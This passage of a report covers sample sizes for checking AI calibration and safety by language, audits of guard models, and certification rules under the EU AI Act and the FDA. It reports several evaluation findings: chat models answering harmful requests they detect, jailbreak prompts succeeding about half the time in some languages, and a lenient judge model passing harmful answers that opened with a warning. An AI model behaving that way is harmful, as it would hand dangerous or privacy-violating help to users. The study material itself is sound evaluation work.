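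A model might also seem safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the request. Azime and colleagues found many replies in African languages that were harmless just because they were garbled or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's replies for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2%. After they corrected for it, Grok's failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in any low-resource language.

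These results come from a chat model's own refusals, not a separate filter, so they don't contradict the findings on Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard. A chat model can detect a harmful request and still answer it, whereas a guard model only has to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different set of requests and again found that 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English. But eight Grok configurations no longer did, and eight GPT configurations now did. The language in which a model is least safe therefore depends on the requests as well as the model, and an operator can't assume that English has the lowest failure rate.

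## How many test cases a separate check needs, and of what kind

An operator who can't predict where a model will fail has to test each language or group separately, with labelled examples for each. In a low-resource language, the operator may have only a hundred. That is enough to detect an error as large as the 27 points of overconfidence in the Swahili example, because the measured value would usually fall between about 17 and 37 points. But a hundred examples are far too few to show that a model is well calibrated, and with so few, some measures make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

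### Calibration error in small samples

Take 100 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted into ten bins of ten. For simplicity, suppose that confidence and true accuracy are both close to 80% in every bin. By chance, many bins will contain seven or nine right answers instead of eight. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each deviation, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling. With $n$ answers per bin and a true accuracy of $a$, the average deviation is about

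$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The measured ECE is therefore about 10%, although the true value is zero. With forty answers per bin it is still about 5%, and each further halving takes four times as many answers.

Unequal sample sizes can make calibration appear to differ between languages when it doesn't. If an evaluator tests this model on 4,000 English answers and 100 Swahili ones, the measured ECE will be about 1.6% in English and 10% in Swahili, even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

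Equal sample sizes remove that problem but can hide a real gap. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with known calibration and found that ECE is most inflated when calibration is perfect. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) reports the same pattern. Any chance deviation increases the measured error in a bin whose true error is zero, but if the true error is 20 points, chance lowers the measured error about as often as it raises it. If a model is calibrated in English and overconfident in Swahili, a small test will therefore inflate the English figure more and make calibration in the two languages look more similar than it is.

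Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting an equal number of answers in each bin. They also tested two better estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the inflation and works best for well-calibrated models. The other uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, and works best for badly calibrated models. When they used standard ECE to choose a recalibration method, they found the best one for only 3 of 10 models, compared with 7 when they used the second estimator.

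Average confidence minus accuracy needs no bins and isn't inflated in this way. At 80% accuracy, its margin of error is about 5.5 points with 200 answers and about 2.5 points with 1,000. But overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel out underconfidence at others.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in medicine. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, they simulated repeated tests of a well-calibrated COVID-19 risk model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across tests. They calculated that a reliable test would need 949 patients, including about 408 who deteriorated.

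In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) suggest at least 100 events, such as deaths, and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because with 100 events the observed risks in their example still varied by 20 to 25 points between tests. Checks on separate groups of patients often have fewer than 100 events. The study of stroke deaths among Jewish and Arab patients, for instance, had 41 deaths in total.

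Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a general limit on how small a calibration error a test can detect. For a model with error rate $\varepsilon$ and $n$ labelled answers, the limit is roughly

$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With $L=1$ and an error rate of 20%, the limit is 10 points for 200 answers and about 6 for 1,000. Halving it takes eight times as many answers, whereas halving the margin of error on accuracy takes only four times as many. The formula describes the worst case and leaves out constants, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

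Finding out which of two models is better calibrated can take less data. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, and in eight of nine comparisons fewer than 200 labelled questions were enough on average. An operator choosing between two models for Swahili may therefore need only a small test if their calibration differs greatly.

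### The gap between the best and worst language

Audits often report the difference between the best-served and worst-served language. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this gap for a system with a true error rate of 10% in every language. The table shows the average gap that arises by chance, in percentage points.

| Languages compared | 50 cases in each | 100 cases in each | 200 cases in each | 400 cases in each | 800 cases in each |
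|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten languages and 100 cases in each, an auditor should expect a gap of 9.2 points between the highest and lowest results even if the system treats every language equally. Adding languages makes the expected gap larger, because extreme results become more likely by chance.

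The bootstrap, the usual way to attach a margin of error, fails for the gap between the best and worst languages. It redraws cases at random from each language's results many times and takes the range that contains 95% of the resulting gaps. In the simulations, this range never included zero when the true gap was zero, because the gap can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the range included it only 64–76% of the time.

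Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the results between languages, keeping the number of cases in each language fixed, and records the gap after each shuffle. Shuffling removes any real difference between languages, so the recorded gaps come from chance alone, and a real disparity should exceed nearly all of them.

By this standard, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20% instead of 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 cases per language. These numbers are nearly the same whether the audit covers 5 languages or 20, but each error rate the auditor wants to compare needs its own set of cases. A filter audit in 20 languages that looks for 5-point differences in both false positives and misses would need 800 harmless and 800 harmful messages per language, or 32,000 in total.

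Similar test cases provide less information than independent ones. In the HateCheck audit, the roughly 140 implicitly hateful sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates. This made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been if the sentences were independent, so the 140 sentences were worth about 50 independent ones.

The audit's main finding still holds after this correction. The share of implicit hate that Qwen3Guard 8B missed differed by 68.6 points between Hindi and English, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. But its false positive rates differed by only 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. PolyGuard's false positive rates also differed by slightly less than expected (12.3 points, compared with 12.6), so its higher rate in Arabic could also be luck.

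### Proving that the error rate is low

Sometimes an operator wants to show that errors are rare in a language, not just to look for a difference. Suppose the operator wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ accepted answers would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=59$. The operator can therefore certify the system after 59 right answers in a row. More generally, $k$ errors in $n$ answers are few enough if

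$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.05^{\,i}\; 0.95^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

This allows one error in 93 answers or two in 124.

A test this small protects users from a bad system, but it also fails most good ones. A system with a true error rate of 4% meets the requirement but has only a 9% chance of getting 59 answers right in a row. The table shows how the true error rate affects the chance of passing.

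| True error rate | Chance of passing, 59 accepted answers | Chance of passing, 124 accepted answers | Accepted answers needed for at least an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 87% | 124 |
| 2% | 30% | 55% | 234 |
| 4% | 9% | 12% | about 2,800 |

The number of test cases needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the limit. An operator can therefore test fewer cases by using a stricter confidence threshold. If this lowers the error rate from 4% to 2%, the test needs about 230 accepted answers instead of 2,800, but more requests will go to a person.

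Testing several thresholds also raises the number of test cases needed. An operator who tests ten thresholds and keeps one that passes has ten chances to pass by luck. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted risk of a false certificate by ten. For a 10% error limit and 90% confidence, this raises the minimum from 22 accepted answers without an error to 44. An operator can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled examples and certifying it on another, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes.

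The same correction applies when an operator certifies several languages and wants to be 95% confident that every certificate is right. For ten languages and a 5% limit on the error rate, each language needs at least 104 answers without an error, instead of 59.

### Why setting a threshold takes fewer labels

The thresholding studies seem to need much less data. Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. Du and colleagues set thresholds for 95% accuracy using different numbers of labelled items, then measured the accuracy of accepted answers on other items:

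| Labels used to set the threshold | Average of 13 languages | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 200 | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| 500 | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Correcting the confidence scores took slightly more data. Fitting a temperature on 50 labels did not improve average ECE, while fitting it on 200 gave about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with 500.

These figures are averages over many random draws of labels, whereas an operator has only one draw. In the African-language study, average coverage was close to the 90% target with as few as 20 labels, but it varied a lot from draw to draw. Its standard deviation was 6 points with 20 labels, about 3 with 100 and 2 with 200. This is what the theory predicts. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of coverage for an error target $\alpha$ and $n$ labels is

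$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

With 100 labels, an operator aiming for 90% coverage will usually get between 84% and 96%, but won't know the exact figure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 labels, which usually keep coverage between 88% and 92%.

Setting a threshold requires only a good estimate of the error rate, while proving that the rate is low enough requires ruling out chance as the reason for a low observed rate. Suppose an operator has 200 labelled Tamil items and sets a threshold that accepts 120 of them, 6 of which are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably close to that. But 6 errors in 120 answers are also compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, even before accounting for the operator's use of the same items to choose the threshold.

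*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between certifying the one threshold an operator has fitted and guaranteeing an average over all the thresholds the operator might have fitted. The basic conformal guarantee applies to the average. Tamil speakers will use a system with one particular threshold, so certifying that threshold is more useful to them.

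### Questions translated by a language model

A check with enough test cases can still give the wrong answer if they are the wrong kind. The cheapest way to get questions in a new language is to have a language model translate English ones. Du and colleagues compared such translations with human ones by giving 25 decision models the same 100 questions in both versions. The table shows results for the reading test Belebele and for XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

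| | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, human translation | Accuracy, model translation | Overconfidence, human translation | Overconfidence, model translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% | 3.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Belebele, Hindi | 98.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 91.2% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 2.9 | 2.7 |

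On Belebele, accuracy in Tamil fell by 15.3 points with human translations but by only 6.2 with the model's translations. Accuracy was higher with the model's translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. An operator who used the model's Tamil questions would have concluded that the decision models were almost perfectly calibrated.

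Du and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are easier for other models because they stay closer to the English. Mistakes by the human translators could also explain part of the difference, since some translated questions may no longer have a clear answer. The experiment used only one translation model and two tests, but it still gives operators good reason not to rely on machine-translated questions alone, because what people write in Tamil doesn't usually read like translated English.

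Operators may also want a language model to supply the right answers, but this has a similar weakness. Wang proves that no method can reliably measure calibration without true labels, because a calibrated model and an overconfident one can give the same answers with the same confidence. A stronger model that knows most of the answers can still supply imperfect labels, but an operator needs some human labels to find out how often those are wrong in Tamil.

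### Test data unlike live traffic

Human-written examples can mislead too if they differ from what users send. In the African tweets that Vangala and Vangala used, the development set didn't match the test set, so coverage fell to 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and to 84.8% in Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. More labels from the development set would only have made the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise.

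Both sets belonged to one published dataset, so the difference between a benchmark and a company's live traffic could easily be larger. The safest test cases are a random sample of real requests, labelled by people who speak the language. Because calibration also varies by task, testing a system on Swahili news articles doesn't show that it is well calibrated on Swahili medical questions.

Random sampling works badly for rare cases. If 0.5% of messages in a language are harmful, finding 200 harmful ones takes a random sample of about 40,000. Operators who want to measure a filter's misses will probably have to combine a smaller random sample with test cases written for the purpose.

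Traffic also changes over time, so a test result goes out of date. Wang estimates how long a certificate lasts by dividing the tolerated calibration error by how fast the error grows. If an operator tolerates 2 points and the error grows by half a point a month, the certificate lasts four months.

### Overlapping groups and missing labels

The number of test cases needed depends heavily on whether an operator checks groups one at a time or in combination. Suppose there are ten languages, two genders and four age groups. With 2,000 well-chosen test cases, an operator can have 200 for each language, 500 for each age group and 1,000 for each gender, because every case counts towards three groups. Checking all 80 combinations with 200 cases each would take 16,000. Correcting for the number of tests adds less. For a 5% error limit, an operator needs at least 59 answers without an error to check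 one group, and at least 144 per group to check 80.

Wang is much more pessimistic and estimates that certifying ten groups to within 2 points would take 1.25 million labels if the smallest group makes up 5% of the population and the model's error rate is 5%. That is more than the roughly 700,000 labels Wang counts as available in medical imaging. But the calculation multiplies the number of labels needed to cover the smallest group by ten, although a single random sample can serve all ten groups. By Wang's formula, each group needs 6,250 labels, so a random sample of 125,000 would contain enough people from even the smallest group. Recruiting people from each group directly would require only 62,500 labels in total.

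Many systems don't record which group a user belongs to, so an operator can't check the groups separately. Asking users to state their background helps, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. A check on people who say they speak a dialect may also miss people who use it only occasionally.

Software can usually detect the language of a message, but Vangala and Vangala note that detection works less well for low-resource languages. Detection errors make a separate threshold less effective. Suppose the software mistakes a fifth of Somali articles for Swahili and applies the Swahili threshold, which gives them only 70% coverage. If the other Somali articles get the intended 90%, coverage for Somali as a whole is 86%. A test that skipped language detection and applied the Somali threshold to every Somali article would miss this problem.

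Using the same software to collect live traffic would not reveal the problem either, because the misidentified articles would end up in the Swahili sample. Short messages, messages that mix languages and Hindi typed in Latin letters are probably the hardest to identify. To find the mistakes, an operator needs people who know the languages to check a random sample of all traffic, whatever language the software assigned to it.

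## Whether each population should be certified before deployment

An operator can choose to check each language or group. A regulator or customer could also require a certificate, meaning evidence before release that a system meets a stated limit for a stated population, such as at most 5% of the answers it sends in Swahili being wrong. The EU's AI Act and American guidance on medical devices both call for performance figures by group, but neither requires a company to certify calibration separately for each population.

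### Accuracy by group in the EU AI Act

The act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider, the company that develops the system, must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

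The European Commission's text of *Article 13* also requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". The Commission's text of *Annex 4* requires accuracy for specific groups, without that qualification, in the technical documentation that providers prepare for the authorities. A regulator should therefore be able to see group figures that the hospital or employer using the system may not get.

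Neither article mentions calibration. A provider could report 95% accuracy in English and 80% in Swahili without saying whether the system's confidence is also lower in Swahili. Article 13 does require information that helps users interpret the output, "where applicable". One could argue that nobody can interpret a confidence score without knowing how often answers with that score are correct in the language concerned, but this is not explicit in the text.

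It is also unclear what level of accuracy is appropriate. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, attributes much of this difficulty to the wide range of techniques and uses the act covers.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

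Independent certification will be rare even then, because providers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III. The main exception is biometric systems such as facial recognition. Many of the systems in the threshold studies, such as voice assistants and news classifiers, probably don't count as high-risk.

### Subgroup tests of American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, comes closer to certifying populations separately. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommends analysing a device's performance in subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can hide worse ones in others. Poor performance in a subgroup could make the device unsafe for those patients and narrow the population it is meant for. A manufacturer might then get authorisation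 for adults but not for children.

The draft also asks manufacturers to explain how they chose any thresholds and whether they calibrated the model's output. If the data lack a characteristic such as ethnicity, the manufacturer can explain why and justify using the data anyway. A device could therefore reach the market without being tested on groups that hospitals don't record.

Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, lists metrics mentioned in the draft, including AUROC, sensitivity (the share of positive cases the device detects) and predictive values. AUROC can't show that a device's scores are too high for one group, but sensitivity and predictive values at the device's actual threshold often could, if the manufacturer reported them by subgroup.

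The guidance is not binding, and the FDA has been slow to finalise it. The agency put the final version on the second of its two priority lists for the 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026, according to MedTech Dive, the director of the agency's device centre still planned to issue it. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency is separately considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

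### A government test in ten languages

Governments have also begun jointly testing models in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

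The institutes started with 699 English prompts, 400 of them from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the translated prompts. Another model labeled each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not, and human annotators reviewed the labels. Where an annotator disagreed with the model, the institutes used the human label.

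On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Scores in other languages tended to be slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English scores. The weakest results were for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, scores were lower in English than in other languages, and one model scored about 14% lower in English than in its best language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

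The judging model was often too lenient. It disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. Its most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, such as one that warned of legal and ethical issues but explained how to run a DNA test on a named man's hair.

The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and any other language. If most of the judge's mistakes went in the same direction, an automatic test could have hidden a real gap. A certificate based on a model's verdicts would therefore need human checks in every language.

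The exercise is a useful example of how to share the work of testing, but not of how to certify calibration, because it measured whether answers were acceptable and not how confident the models were. Both models are also old, and most languages were tested only once, with few annotators.

### Four designs applied to one company

A regulator that wanted to go further could choose among several designs. Suppose an insurer's software answers customers' questions in three languages. It sends an answer only when its confidence is at least 95%, and passes other questions to staff. If it were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it sends would be wrong, so the regulator uses 5% as the limit. The table shows the true figures for one month.

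| | Answers sent | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 3,600 | 4.0% |
| Swahili | 9,000 | 720 | 8.0% |
| Somali | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 4,520 | 4.5% |

#### A separate certificate for each population

The insurer could use the software in English but not in Swahili or Somali. This would prevent 920 wrong answers a month but also withhold 9,080 right ones. The insurer would pay for three tests and for extra staff. If it didn't hire the extra staff, its Swahili- and Somali-speaking customers would suffer most of the harm.

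The insurer could also reapply with a stricter confidence threshold in Swahili. If the certificate limited only errors, the insurer could pass by setting a threshold so strict that staff had to answer almost everything. The certificate should therefore also state the acceptance rate, so that customers and regulators can see how much of the service is automatic.

Separate certificates miss failures within each population, such as a much higher error rate for speakers of one English dialect.

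#### A pooled certificate with published group figures

A pooled certificate would let the software run in all three languages, because only 4.5% of all answers are wrong. It protects small groups very little. If $w_g$ is a group's share of the answers and $e_g$ its error rate, the requirement is

$$\sum_g w_g\,e_g \le 5\%.$$

With the English and Swahili figures unchanged, the system would still pass if 68% of its Somali answers were wrong.

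Publishing the figure for each language makes such a failure visible, but someone has to act on it. A public agency with many Somali clients might refuse to buy the software, but the insurer gets only 1% of its questions in Somali, so it has little reason to refuse. The wrong answers would go to Somali speakers, most of whom would probably never see the published figures.

This design also saves less work than it seems to, because a useful calibration figure for Somali still requires labelled Somali answers, though fewer than a certificate does. The company may also choose which groups to report on, and readers can't see a failure in a group it leaves out.

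The AI Act's rules on accuracy resemble this design, except that the group figures don't have to reach the public.

#### A limit for the worst-served group

A regulator could instead block the whole release if any group's error rate exceeds a limit. If the limit were the same 5%, the insurer would have to pass the same tests as with separate certificates, but a failure in Somali would also block the English service.

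That gives the developer a strong reason to improve the Somali service, because 99% of its business depends on doing so. But the insurer could get the same result by removing Somali and lose only 1% of its answers. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require service in Somali as well as limit errors. English speakers would also have to wait, even though the system already works for them.

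The limit may also have to be looser in practice. A 10% limit would let the insurer serve Swahili speakers with twice the error rate it has for English speakers. A developer can't meet this kind of limit by making the English service worse, as it could with a limit on the gap between groups. But the regulator would have to allow for sampling error, especially with many languages.

#### Deferral until someone has tested the language

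The regulator could also let the software run only in languages that someone has tested, and require staff to answer questions in all others. If nobody had tested Somali, the insurer's staff would have to answer 1,000 more questions a month, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. Somali speakers would wait longer but wouldn't get the software's mistakes.

Meanwhile, the software could record the answers it would have given and its confidence in them. After a month, the insurer would have 1,000 real Somali questions with answers from staff, enough for a reasonable test and more realistic than translated English questions. If the software passed, the insurer could switch it on in Somali and have staff check a sample of its answers. A sample of 100 a month would probably detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 20%, but not a rise to 8%.

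Deferral to staff works well alongside separate certificates because it provides a service in the meantime and produces the labelled data for the test. It depends on having staff who speak the language and answer correctly, and without them users are effectively refused service. Deferral also misses groups that the software can't recognise, such as speakers of an untested English dialect.

### Averages and access

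The main argument for separate certificates is that averages hide poor results for the people a system serves worst, which is also why the FDA recommends subgroup analysis. The usual reply is that publishing each group's figures solves this without barring anyone from using the system. That works if buyers read the figures and can choose another product. It works less well for a guard model that blocks people's messages, because the people affected don't choose the filter.

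The strongest argument against separate certificates is that speakers of small languages could lose access altogether. A test of 1,000 answers requires about 1% of the insurer's monthly answers in English but all of its monthly answers in Somali, so a company may decide that Somali isn't worth the expense. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a related argument about medical devices in general, warning that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

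Whether losing access harms people depends on what a mistake costs them. Suppose a right answer benefits a customer by $b$ and a wrong one costs the customer $h$, both compared with getting no answer. With an error rate of $e$, the service helps on average if

$$(1-e)\,b > e\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{h}{b} < \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

At the Somali error rate of 20%, the service is better than nothing as long as a wrong answer does less than 4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At the 5% limit, the threshold is 19 times. A single limit for all uses therefore makes little sense. Answers about an office's opening hours can be worth having even if a fifth of them are wrong, because a mistake means a wasted trip, but advice about a medicine's dose is not worth having at that error rate.

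If customers have an alternative, such as a Somali-speaking clerk or nurse, the software has to do better than that person. It could also do harm by replacing them.

The FDA's proposal for generative AI offers a way to decide which devices need strict tests. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the approach, the proposal classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Applied to languages, this would require a separate certificate for each language only for systems that act without review on serious matters. Published figures might be enough for a tool whose suggestions a doctor can easily check.

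Governments could also reduce the cost for small languages by paying for shared tests. The institutes in the joint exercise put their prompts online, where any developer can use them. Many companies could use one well-made Swahili test. It wouldn't replace a test on each company's own task, though, and developers might train their models on a public test.

### Which groups to include

Another objection is that the list of groups has no natural end. A regulator that starts with languages will soon face dialects, then age groups within dialects. Cantonese, for example, has more than 85 million native speakers and about a dozen spoken dialects. For the joint exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts into the Hong Kong dialect but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were invalid in Canada. A certificate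 for "Cantonese" based on that test might not hold in Hong Kong.

A regulator could limit the list to languages that a developer officially supports. Vij and colleagues recommend that developers test with material written in the languages of the countries where they deploy their models, especially officially supported languages. But one of the two models they tested officially supports only English, although it can answer in other languages. If official support were the only criterion, its developer could have skipped nine of the study's ten languages. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since it requires information about groups on which the provider intends the system to be used.

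Actual use seems a better criterion. A regulator could require a test once a language passes a certain number of requests a month, with a lower threshold for riskier uses. This would still leave out small languages, which would have to be handled by deferral, and groups that nobody records, where complaints or spot checks might reveal problems.

Testing some populations is better than testing none, even if the list is incomplete. A short list that included Arabic and Hindi would have exposed the guard models that missed most of the implicit hate in those languages. The main risk is that companies and customers treat a certificate for the listed groups as proof that the system works for everyone.

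### Privacy

To check a system by ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, a developer needs information about people that EU law treats as special categories of personal data and restricts the use of. EU law now lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. Under the regulation, this permission creates no duty to look for bias outside high-risk systems.

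The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards for the permission.

The safeguards could make repeated certification difficult. A developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may then have no data to test the next version. It also cannot pass the data to others or give them access, which seems to rule out sending the data to an independent certifier. The developer could run the test itself and show the certifier only the results, but the certifier would have to trust that the developer ran it properly.

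A developer could also pay volunteers who explicitly consent to share their background and have their questions used as a test, though volunteers may differ from other users.

The privacy problem is smaller for languages. A developer can test Swahili questions without knowing who wrote them, and language isn't a special category of personal data. Dialect is more sensitive because it can reveal a person's ethnic origin. Software that guessed each user's dialect to choose a threshold would create the kind of record that privacy law tries to limit, even if the aim was to treat the person fairly.

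### Model updates

A certificate applies only to the version tested, but developers update models often. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a new version can get much worse at a task in Tamil while hardly changing in English.

Repeating every test on a new version is cheaper if the answers come from a fixed list of options, because the right answers stay the same and the developer doesn't have to pay for new labels. For free-text answers, someone has to judge the new replies, and the joint exercise suggests that a model can't do this alone. Old questions also become less useful over time, especially if they end up in training data.

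American device law already has a procedure for planned updates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application and then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective and meets the plan's performance requirements. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Article 13 of the AI Act also covers planned changes, requiring providers to describe in the instructions any that they had decided on at the time of the first assessment.

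The same procedure could work for languages. The insurer's plan might require a test in every certified language before each update goes live. If the new version failed in Swahili, the insurer could keep the old version for Swahili or send Swahili questions back to staff. The failure would not delay the update in other languages, but the insurer would have to maintain two versions, and Swahili speakers might stay on the older one for a long time.
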